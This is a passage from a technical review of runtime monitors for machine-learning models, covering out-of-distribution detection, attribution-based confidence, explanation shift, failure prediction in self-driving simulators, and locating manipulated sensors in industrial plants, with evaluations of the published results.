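Both GAIA scores beat the confidence baseline on the networks trained from scratch. On the pretrained networks, GAIA-A did no better than the baseline, and on ImageNet it was slightly worse than guessing. The distance scores did best on the pretrained networks. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that methods such as GAIA detect. Developers of medical software often start from a pretrained network because labelled scans are scarce, so GAIA's published CIFAR results may not carry over to their systems.

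Seleznova and colleagues' own detector uses gradients with respect to the network's weights. It computes the average gradient g for each class in the training data and measures how much of a new image's gradient lies in the space that these averages span:

s = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

P is the projection onto that space. A low score means that the image is unfamiliar. If the gradient is (3, 4) and familiar images vary only along the first axis, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC in the study, with 0.940 on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network and 0.821 and 0.902 on the two ImageNet networks. It is steadier than GAIA, but it uses gradients over weights, which don't attribute the score to parts of the image, so a reviewer has no map to inspect.

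None of these figures measures how well a detector finds the model's errors.

### Changing the features that matter most

GAIA analyses an image as it is. Attribution-based confidence instead changes the image slightly and records whether the output holds. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, compute an attribution for each feature of the input, then create many neighbouring inputs by altering features chosen according to their attributions. The confidence is

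c = (neighbours that keep the original label) / (all neighbours)

If 93 of 100 neighbours keep the label, c is 0.93. The attributions are needed because a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, most of which have little effect on the output. Random changes would mostly alter those pixels, so even a fragile output would usually stay the same.

The method needs neither the training data nor a separate calibration step, which is convenient for a hospital or manufacturer that has bought a model. It requires one run of the model per neighbour, in addition to the attribution itself. Jha and colleagues report that confidence and accuracy were both low on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. This is encouraging, but average confidence and average accuracy can fall together even if the confidence score cannot separate correct from wrong outputs within the same set of images. A developer would still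 have to measure AUROC_f, or recall at a fixed number of false alarms.

Medical images pose a particular problem for the method because valid evidence is sometimes very small. If a model correctly finds a hairline fracture, altering a few pixels along the line could remove the finding, so the correct output would receive low confidence. If a model bases a wrong label on a broad skin fold, enough of the fold might survive the changes to keep the label and give it high confidence.

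An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that such inputs often depend on a small number of features with high attribution. Their form of the deletion test blacks out the top 1% of the pixels with positive Integrated Gradients values, then the top 2%, and so on until the label changes. The percentage blacked out at that point is the image's robustness. For example, if an image has 200 pixels with positive values and the label changes when four are black, its robustness is 2%. An unusually low value suggests an attack.

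In their experiments on handwritten digits, the original images generally kept their label when the top 10% of attributions were masked. Masking had a stronger effect on images with adversarial patches, which are printed stickers designed to force a particular output. A poster on the same project, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on these images. A patch has to be compact to be printable, which concentrates the attribution in one place.

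The procedure tests only one masked image at each step. The 2019 analysis justifies this by assuming that removing more positive features always pushes the output in the same direction, but a neural network need not behave that way. An attacker who knows about the test could also try to spread the influence over more pixels. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is not foolproof.

Attribution methods can also relate a model's output to other examples instead of to pixels. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a small set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally. The method makes many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights, and records how the loss on each input varies from copy to copy. If the model recognises the aeroplanes in two photographs by their wings, the losses on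 those photographs should rise and fall together. If a new input's loss is only weakly correlated with those of the trusted inputs, the model may have reached its output in an abnormal way.

Most of their tests concern backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. For one CIFAR-10 model, they also plotted the correlations for ordinary, adversarial and unfamiliar images. Adversarial images formed clusters separate from ordinary images of the same class, and unfamiliar images lay further away. The plot used all the test images at once, which isn't possible for a monitor that has to assess each case as it arrives. The method also takes more computation than one that needs a single run of the model, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a less demanding monitor.

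### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that objects that look nothing like the training images are often hard to detect, although one would expect them to be easy. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

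Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether 40 detectors could pick out photographs that contained ink or a chart. They labelled these objects by colour and grouped them by distance from the average lesion colour, a reddish brown. Red, orange and yellow counted as similar, and green, blue, purple, black and grey as dissimilar. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on a convolutional network, averaged over 25 training runs.

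| Detector | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Chart, similar | Chart, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| PCX | 0.756 | 0.648 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| GAIA-A | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.506 | 0.477 |
| Confidence baseline | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.731 | 0.724 | 0.612 | 0.592 |

PCX checks an output by comparing how much each internal concept contributed to it with the typical pattern for the predicted class. Like the distance scores, it did much worse on ink of a dissimilar colour. Across the study, detectors based on internal features lost 7.1 points on average, while those based on the model's output lost 1.5.

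The ink results need some caution because only 22 photographs contained red ink alone. Anthony and colleagues therefore tested the effect of colour by changing only the colour of the charts. Turning the similar charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the dissimilar charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour alone therefore has an effect, although it is small for charts.

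The table also favours detectors with more settings to tune, because Anthony and colleagues reported each detector's best setting on the test images for each type of object. They tried 66 layers for the Mahalanobis score and 330 combinations of settings for nearest neighbours, but GAIA-A and the confidence baseline had only one setting each. A developer has to choose the layer before seeing the unfamiliar images, so the distance scores would probably do worse in practice.

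GAIA-A did even worse on other networks. On a vision transformer, its AUROC on ink was 0.35 for similar colours and 0.31 for dissimilar ones, so it tended to rate photographs with ink as more normal than those without. Reversing the score would help on that network but would make GAIA-A fail on the convolutional one. Retraining could also reduce GAIA-A to roughly chance level. When Anthony and colleagues trained the convolutional network with slight random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, the network's classification accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, but GAIA-A's AUROC on similar ink fell from 0.69 to 0.49.

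They repeated the experiment on photographs of industrial parts. On metal nuts, PCX scored 0.51 for ink of one colour and 0.49 for the other, so it could not tell clean nuts from marked ones. The test had only 16 marked nuts, but its result is still a reason not to assume that a monitor based on concepts is more reliable than one based on pixels.

The effect also appeared on chest X-rays. Anthony and colleagues started with networks that had learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which is bright on the film. They added small squares covering 1% of each image, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score dropped by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. They then trained new networks on X-rays in which they had darkened the heart. With these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC dropped by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright. The same square can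 therefore be easier or harder to detect depending on what the model has learned to recognise.

A likely explanation lies in how distance scores treat normal variation. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = Σ uₖ² / λₖ

where uₖ is the image's deviation from the class average in direction k and λₖ is the variance of the training images in that direction. A deviation of 3 adds 36 to the distance if the variance is 0.25, but only 1 if the variance is 9. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to fall in directions with high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so the score largely discounts them. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. They chose these directions using the charts and tested the repair on ink, which is reasonable evidence that it transfers. It did not help every detector, and a developer needs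 examples of unwanted objects in several colours to apply it.

The missed cases matter clinically. Among photographs with a single colour of ink, 1,481 had purple ink and 839 had black. The classifier's accuracy was about 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black. A validation study that used mainly red marks would therefore overestimate how well the monitor detects the ink doctors actually use. Similarly, for an X-ray model that looks for bright structures, the validation study should include dark artefacts as well as bright ones.

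### Explanation shift in a population

When a model works on tables of patient data or sensor readings, a monitor can compare many explanations at once. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of explanations on old and new data. The method uses Shapley values and needs no labels for the new cases.

The simplest version applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the Shapley values of one feature at a time. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. For example, if 50% of the old values and 56% of the new ones are above zero, D is at least 0.06.

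The other version trains a classifier to tell old explanations from new ones. The steps are:

1. Compute Shapley values for validation cases that the model did not train on, and label them 0.
2. Compute Shapley values for the new cases, and label them 1.
3. Train a classifier on half of this combined set to predict the label.
4. Measure its AUROC on the other half.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference. If it is clearly higher, the classifier's weights indicate which features' contributions have changed. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression, which is easy to interpret but mainly detects changes in a feature's average contribution, so it would tend to miss a feature whose contributions had become more variable around the same average.

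The main example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome Y = X₁·X₂ plus a little noise. The inputs are independent in the old data but have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, although each input's own distribution is unchanged. Two machine sensors might behave like this if their readings started to rise together while each stayed within its usual range.

Suppose the model has learned the product exactly. Knowing only x₁ does not change its expected output, because X₂ is zero on average, and the same holds for x₂. All of the output comes from knowing both, so the two features share it equally:

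φ₁ = φ₂ = x₁x₂ / 2

In the old data, the average of X₁·X₂ is 0, so the average Shapley value is also 0. In the new data, the average product equals the correlation, 0.2, so the average Shapley value rises to 0.1. The share of positive values rises from 50% to about 56%, because the inputs more often have the same sign.

Mougan and colleagues ran this experiment with a model made of decision trees and 50,000 cases in each dataset. Tests on the inputs found no significant difference between the datasets, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. Tests on the two Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

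The example shows that testing one input at a time can miss a shift, but not that explanations are needed to detect it. Each Shapley value is half of the model's output, so a test on the outputs would have detected the same shift. Tests on both inputs together can also detect it. Two further examples show more clearly what the explanations add.

In the first example, the model computes x₁ + x₂. In the old data, X₁ lies between 0 and 1 and X₂ between 1 and 2; in the new data, these ranges are swapped. The distribution of the outputs does not change, so monitoring the outputs does not reveal the shift. The average Shapley value of X₁, however, rises from 0 to 1, and that of X₂ falls from 0 to −1. In the second example, a third input changes, but the model does not use it. A test on the inputs raises an alarm, although the explanations and outputs stay the same.

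For a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to census data from 2018. The explanations had changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. All of these tests use tabular data, and Mougan and colleagues leave open whether the method is useful for images. A hospital could still pool a simple summary of its attribution maps, as in the earlier comparison of chest X-ray attributions between hospitals.

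### A shift without a loss of accuracy

An explanation shift shows that the model is using its inputs differently, but its predictions may still be correct. In the example with swapped ranges, if the true outcome is still X₁ + X₂, the model makes no errors on the new data. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward would probably see a large shift in the contribution of age, but the model might be just as accurate for the new patients.

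Accuracy can also fall without any shift in the inputs or their attributions, because Shapley values depend on the model and the inputs but not on the true outcomes. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and the hospital starts phoning every patient after discharge. Fewer patients return, so the predicted risks become too high. But the patients and the model are the same, so every explanation is too. This change in how outcomes relate to inputs is called concept shift, and Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect it. No other monitor that lacks outcomes can detect it either, unless it relies on assumptions about how the outcomes have changed.

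Whether a test raises an alarm also depends on the sample size. With 50,000 cases in each group, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.009, which may be far too small to matter. With 200 cases in each group, D has to exceed about 0.14, so the test would usually miss the shift of 0.06 in the example. Testing many features adds false alarms. If a monitor tests 20 independent features at the 5% level each month, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed.

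For these reasons, the alarm threshold should depend on the size of the shift as well as on its p-value. A developer can compute the classifier's AUROC between pairs of ordinary past months and set the threshold above the usual range. The reference data should stay fixed, because a slow drift may never cross the threshold if each month is compared only with the one before.

### Responding to an alarm

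The first thing to check after an alarm is the data, because a data fault can harm the model immediately and can be repaired without retraining. A laboratory may have changed its units, a technician may have replaced a sensor, or a software update may have filled a missing field with zeros. The features whose attributions changed most are a good place to start. Mougan and colleagues note that Lundberg and colleagues had earlier monitored SHAP values to find such faults.

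If the data are sound, reviewers have to label a random sample of recent cases, as in the silent trial. If accuracy has dropped from 95% to 90%, a sample of 400 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%, which excludes the old value. Detecting a smaller drop, or one confined to a small group of patients, requires more cases.

The precautions taken while the labels are being collected depend on the hazard. A hospital might send all cases from the affected group to a doctor, while the operator of an industrial machine might return to a simpler controller. If the labelled sample shows that accuracy is unchanged, the developer can add the new population to the reference data and record why. If accuracy has fallen, the developer may have to recalibrate or retrain the model, and the monitor then needs new reference explanations and a new threshold. Reviewers should also check random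 samples at regular intervals when there is no alarm, since that is the only way to find a concept shift.

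## Predicting failures in vehicles and industrial control systems

A self-driving car usually leaves the road after small steering errors add up over several seconds, so a monitor may have time to warn of the failure before it happens. But the monitor has to check thousands of moments an hour, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more alarms than anyone can act on. ThirdEye, which monitors a steering network through its attribution maps, performed better than a simpler camera monitor in its first evaluation but worse in another two years later. In industrial plants, a separate detector usually raises the alarm, and attributions help operators find the faulty or manipulated sensor.

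### How ThirdEye turns maps into alarms

ThirdEye monitors DAVE-2, a small convolutional network from Nvidia that converts a camera image into a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. The network learns by imitating a human driver. Stocco and colleagues chose SmoothGrad to explain it because, unlike Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad works for networks that output a number instead of a class. The monitor works in five steps:

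1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for the steering angle from 20 noisy copies of the camera image.
2. Reduce the map to a score: its average intensity, its change since the last frame, or an autoencoder's error in reproducing it.
3. Take the highest score within a window of about one second.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the window scores from normal driving.
5. Raise an alarm when a new window scores above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

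The score for change over time has an odd property. Its published formula is

Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) / N

where hₜ is the map at time t and N is the number of values in it. Increases and decreases cancel in this sum, so the score equals the change in the map's average intensity. If attribution moved from the road to the trees without changing in total, the score would be zero. The software may differ from the formula, because a Gamma distribution cannot describe negative scores.

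The threshold method comes from an earlier monitor called SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Without using the steering network, SelfOracle trains an autoencoder to reproduce camera images from normal driving and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. For one dataset, the Gamma distribution fitted to these errors had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which puts the average error at 0.038, the 95th percentile at 0.056 and the 99.9th at 0.076. The fitted distribution is useful because normal driving produces few extreme errors. Without it, any threshold above the highest observed error would seem to have a false alarm rate of zero.

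A monitor can rank situations well and still miss most failures if its alarm threshold is too strict. One version of SelfOracle predicted each frame from earlier ones and had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the 0.924 of the best autoencoder. With both thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the autoencoder detected 77% of failures and the frame predictor detected only 10%. The frame predictor raised no false alarms in normal driving, so its threshold was much stricter than intended.

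### The 2022 evaluation

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity simulator, where a car drives around a closed track at 30 miles per hour. They recorded 51 laps in rain, fog, snow or changing light, which the steering network had not seen in training. They also recorded 20 laps in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks, such as ones trained on wrong labels. The car left the road 349 times, and faulty networks caused two thirds of these failures. A warning counted if it came in a one-second window up to three seconds before the failure.

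With the change-over-time score, ThirdEye had an average F3 of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. It caught 99% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct. Its advantage was clearest with faulty networks. In one example, a faulty network drives straight on at a right-hand bend. The camera image looks normal until the car is off the road, so SelfOracle reacts too late. ThirdEye's score rises a few seconds earlier.

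ThirdEye's reported lead over SelfOracle in average F3 may be too large. For extreme weather, the results table gives SelfOracle an average precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F3 of 33, but that precision and recall imply an F3 of about 68. Averaging over different conditions can cause some mismatch, but ThirdEye's F3 scores for the same weather are within about seven points of the values implied by their precision and recall. If 68 is right, SelfOracle's overall average rises to about 69 and ThirdEye's lead shrinks from 28 points to 16.

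### Why the ranking reversed

Two years later, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, co-written by two of ThirdEye's creators, Stocco and Tonella, reported a re-evaluation. It used the same simulator and types of failure, with 265 failures in total, and added two methods that measure the steering network's uncertainty. The more successful method was a deep ensemble, which measures how much the outputs of several networks differ. Suppose five steering networks propose angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. Their average is 2 degrees and their variance is 0.004. In fog, they might propose −3, 1, 2, 4 and 6 degrees, which also average 2 but have a variance of 9.2. The higher variance indicates a problem that can't be detected from the average. The other method, dropout, measures how much one network's output varies when random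 parts of the network are switched off.

The table compares the F3 scores from both evaluations, with precision and recall averaged over the three types of failure. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Average F3 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, 2022 | 80 | 80 | 96 | 85 | 44 | 99 |
| SelfOracle, 2022 | 33 | 69 | 69 | 57 | 31 | 86 |
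| ThirdEye, 2024 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24 | 88 |
| SelfOracle, 2024 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 79 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 94 |

The re-evaluation corrected the window length. The 2022 study had treated 15 frames as one second, but different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. SelfOracle's original recordings ran at 10 to 13 frames a second, so 15 frames could last up to 1.5 seconds. A shorter window has fewer frames in which ThirdEye can detect a brief spike, which may be why its recall in moderate weather fell from 96% to 75%.

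In the re-evaluation, the researchers also chose each method's threshold from five candidates, instead of using the 95th percentile for all. SelfOracle did best at the 99th percentile and the ensembles at the 99.9th. The stricter threshold probably explains much of the rise in SelfOracle's precision. ThirdEye still did best at the 95th percentile, which suggests that its scores before a failure were often only slightly higher than in normal driving. The researchers did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also chose the thresholds using the same failures they used for the final scores, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

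ThirdEye still beat SelfOracle on faulty networks, by 84 to 57. This supports the argument that an attribution map can reveal a badly trained network when the camera image cannot. But the ensembles did better than both, even though their networks were sound, newly trained and had not driven the car. These networks presumably disagreed because the faulty network had driven the car into unusual positions. If every network in an ensemble had learned from the same wrong labels, they might all agree on the wrong steering angle. The re-evaluation did not test whether ThirdEye's score would catch failures that an ensemble misses, so it is unknown how much ThirdEye would add to an ensemble.

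A more recent comparison also casts doubt on the need to look inside the model. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) predicted the failures of a network that plans the car's path. A monitor trained on the planner's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a network that draws a map of the lanes, the figures were 0.780 with internal activity and 0.825 with the outputs alone. Internal activity is not an attribution map, but developers of an explanation-based check should also compare it with a monitor based on inputs and outputs.

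### What each monitor costs to run

The re-evaluation measured computing time without a graphics processor. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, an ensemble of 50 took 17.7, SelfOracle took 12.8 and dropout with 32 runs took 13.6. ThirdEye took 105 times as long as an ensemble. If that refers to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye needed about 0.26 seconds per image, which limits it to about four frames a second. A graphics processor would reduce the delay, but SmoothGrad would still have to run the network forwards and backwards 20 times per frame.

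ThirdEye used 7.3 gigabytes of memory, the ensemble of 50 used 1.37, and SelfOracle used 27.6. SelfOracle's figure seems too high for a small autoencoder and probably reflects how the researchers ran it. These figures don't include the work of training and maintaining every member of an ensemble, which is easy for a 4.7-megabyte network like DAVE-2 but much harder for the large networks that handle city traffic. ThirdEye and SelfOracle can monitor an existing network without retraining it.

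### Alarms per hour

A monitor that judges one window a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. In normal driving, the threshold determines how many of these are false alarms:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 180 |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 36 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.01% | 0.36 |

At its published threshold, ThirdEye would warn the driver every 20 seconds. Even with a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, a car that left the road once in 100 hours would produce 360 false alarms for every real failure. Precision is much higher in the simulator because the car failed about five times per lap in the 2022 recordings.

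Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the warning by a second. A 5% rate would fall to 0.25%, or nine an hour, only if successive windows were independent, and they are not, because one second of road looks much like the next. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent windows without a false alarm, which requires at least 50 minutes of normal driving. The re-evaluation had one normal lap for each of its three sets of failures.

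The expected false-alarm rate also applies only to the conditions used to set the threshold, so the threshold needs to account for conditions the car regularly meets, such as light rain. With its threshold at the 99th percentile, SelfOracle's best autoencoder raised false alarms in 0.2% of normal windows, each about three seconds long. When the light or weather changed but no failure followed, the rate was 5.2%. This is an increase from roughly two false alarms an hour to about 60.

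### From the simulator to the road

Both evaluations of ThirdEye used only the Udacity simulator, and the second lists tests on physical vehicles as future work. One reason to use a simulator is that SelfOracle's developers found no crashes in public recordings of real driving. They also cite a study in which steering networks made similar errors on simulated and real images. This supports testing the steering network in a simulator, but a monitor's threshold depends on how much its scores vary in normal driving. Real roads add tunnels, shadows, dirt and camera vibration, which could all increase that variation.

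The time available to respond also depends on speed. At the braking rate in the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs at least 1.3 seconds' warning to stop in time, so a three-second warning leaves 1.7 seconds to react. At 70 miles per hour, it needs at least 3.1 seconds, so the same warning would come too late for a full stop.

In earlier research, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used recordings of real driving. They trained one model to drive and a second to predict where the first would differ from the human driver, and found that these differences were predictable. But because a human was driving in every recording, the model's errors could not build up and carry the car off course, as they can in a simulator. The result supports failure prediction on real images in general, but does not show whether attribution maps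 help.

Failures are also harder to predict in city traffic than on an empty track. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched simulated urban drives for near misses and replayed them with small changes, such as a different vehicle in the other lane. Their tool uses positions, speeds and turning rates to predict whether two paths might cross. The search exposed 38% more failures when this tool selected the moments to replay than when SelfOracle did. They used the predictions for testing before release, not for live warnings. Still, the result suggests that danger in traffic often comes from where other vehicles are heading, and that a collision can happen even when the preceding image looks familiar.

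### Explaining which conditions make perception unreliable

An explanation can also describe the conditions in which a model tends to fail. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, developed a monitor that learns rules such as "at night on a clear city street with very low brightness, the detector is unreliable". A safety engineer can read such a rule and exclude those conditions from the car's permitted use. The rules do not explain how the detector reached its output.

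The monitor sorts training images into groups by weather, scene, time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. Each group has a typical example and a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss an object. The groups are fuzzy, which means that an image can belong to one partially. Its membership is

μ = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is its distance from the typical example and σ is the spread of the group. An image at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5, and one at 3σ has 0.1.

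Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on the errors that YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, made on about 6,000 photographs from real drives. The monitor found ten groups and rated two unreliable, one on city streets on clear nights and the other on city streets on overcast days. The researchers excluded these conditions and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of a validation set, alongside other classifiers and a monitor that raised alarms at random. The table gives the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. In the first three columns, any missed object counts as a failure, while in the last three, only misses that could cause a crash into a stopped car ahead count.

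| Monitor | Gain, any miss | Hazard, any miss | Cost, any miss | Gain, crash risk | Hazard, crash risk | Cost, crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

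The fuzzy monitor kept the detector available almost all the time, mainly because it flagged only 3.2% of the images. The detector had missed an object in 55% of the flagged images, compared with 41% of all images, so the alarms were somewhat better than chance. But the monitor caught only 4% of all misses and none of those that could cause a crash. There were only about 11 of these dangerous misses, so this result is uncertain. Some other monitors caught more of them but rejected a large share of the images. Gain and hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums for any miss range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between monitors mean little.

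Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to excluding unreliable conditions, which left little for the monitor to detect. This explanation is plausible for the rare crash risks, but less so for ordinary misses, which still affected 41% of the images. The rules seem more useful for deciding where a car may operate than for warning of errors during a drive.

### Finding the manipulated sensor in a plant

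A water plant has dozens of sensors and actuators, such as level gauges, pumps and valves. A common type of anomaly detector predicts each one's next value from recent values and raises an alarm when the total squared error is too large. The alarm does not identify the cause. If an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading, a pump may start, a valve may close and other readings may change, and all of them can look abnormal by the time the alarm sounds.

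Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested how well attributions locate the manipulated component. They used 67 manipulations from two real water systems in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The simplest method ranks components by the detector's prediction error for each one. With three neural network detectors, it ranked the manipulated component first in only 24% to 39% of detected attacks, and in the top ten in 66% to 72%. An earlier study had reported success in eight attacks but had evaluated only ten.

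They also tried a gradient map of the total error, SHAP, and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security applications. They scored each method by dividing the rank it gave the manipulated component by the number of components, so lower is better. A score of 0.2 in a plant with 50 components means tenth place on average. At the moment of the alarm, ranking by prediction error did better, scoring between 0.14 and 0.19, while the more elaborate methods scored between 0.19 and 0.26.

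The main problem was the timing of the alarms. The detectors look at the last 50 time steps, so most of that data is still normal if an alarm comes right after the attack begins. If it comes much later, the effects have spread to other components. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor did not trigger the alarm by itself, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the plant had reacted. One detector caught 103 manipulations, but only ten of the alarms came between 50 and 99 steps after the manipulation began, when attributions tended to work best.

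When Fung and colleagues used data that began exactly when the attack started, LEMNA's score for that detector improved from 0.246 to 0.112. LEMNA scored about as well on attacks the detector had missed. An operator does not know the start time during an attack, but an investigator could estimate it afterwards from stored data.

The type of component also matters. The table gives the same detector's scores when the data begin at the start of the attack. Lower scores are better.

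| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous settings | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Gradient map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

All the methods had trouble with on/off actuators such as valves, probably because they treat the two states as ordinary numbers. Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones. LEMNA's score worsened from 0.070 to 0.252 when the attacker manipulated several components at once, so an attacker with enough access can mislead the investigation.

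Because the methods have different weaknesses, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. After scaling each score s, they used

sensors: s(error) + s(gradient) + s(LEMNA)

actuators: s(error) + β × [s(gradient) + s(LEMNA)]

The combination performed better than each method alone, and worked best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. These settings were chosen on the same attacks used to evaluate the combination, so they would need to be tested again for a new plant.

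They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of such a list from 1 to 5. A list of ten components scored 4.3 if it omitted the culprit 5% of the time, but 1.6 if it did so 40% of the time. An unfiltered list of all 34 components scored 2.4. The simple error ranking omitted the culprit from its top ten in about 30% of detected attacks, so it may be hardly more useful than the unfiltered list.

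Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 36 attacks on one of the same water systems. For 14 of them, its method scored zero for finding the right components among its top three. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises LIME, SHAP and LEMNA for focusing on single components and neglecting how sensors and actuators affect each other. It proposes a model with a term for each pair of components, so that it can trace a pump's odd behaviour back to the level sensor that controls the pump.

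A wrong attribution can be worse than none if operators act on it. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated an oilfield monitor with a limit of 0.05 false alarms a day, or one every 20 days. At that limit, a monitor that made a decision every second could raise a false alarm only about once in 1.7 million decisions. The simulated monitor met the limit, but the median delay before an alarm was 7.3 hours for faults and 1.7 hours for attacks.

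When it raised an alarm, the monitor correctly identified only 42% of attacks, because early signs of an attack resemble a fault. Operators who always acted on the most likely cause would dismiss the other 58% as harmless. The average cost of this policy was 8.8 units, compared with 4.3 for treating every alarm as serious. Allowing an analyst to review alarms reduced the cost to 3.2, and waiting six hours before deciding reduced it to 2.6. Operators can sometimes wait that long in an oilfield, but not when a car is about to leave the road.

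## Flagging individual errors in medical imaging

Warning time matters less in radiology than in driving. Alarms mainly need to flag the outputs that are incorrect. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether they do, with different results. On chest X-rays, attribution maps barely improved error detection beyond what the model's own confidence scores achieved. On cancer scans, the model's internal features detected failures in an unfamiliar dataset where confidence scores did no better than chance. The cancer study used weaker baselines, which may explain part of the difference.

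### Enrichment and confidence at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding, such as pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive predictions were false, depending on the model and the site.

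The confidence baseline is the margin between the model's probability p and its decision threshold t, on a log-odds scale:

margin = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(t / (1 − t))

If p is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.3, the margin is 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. A margin close to zero means the model only just reported or only just rejected the finding.

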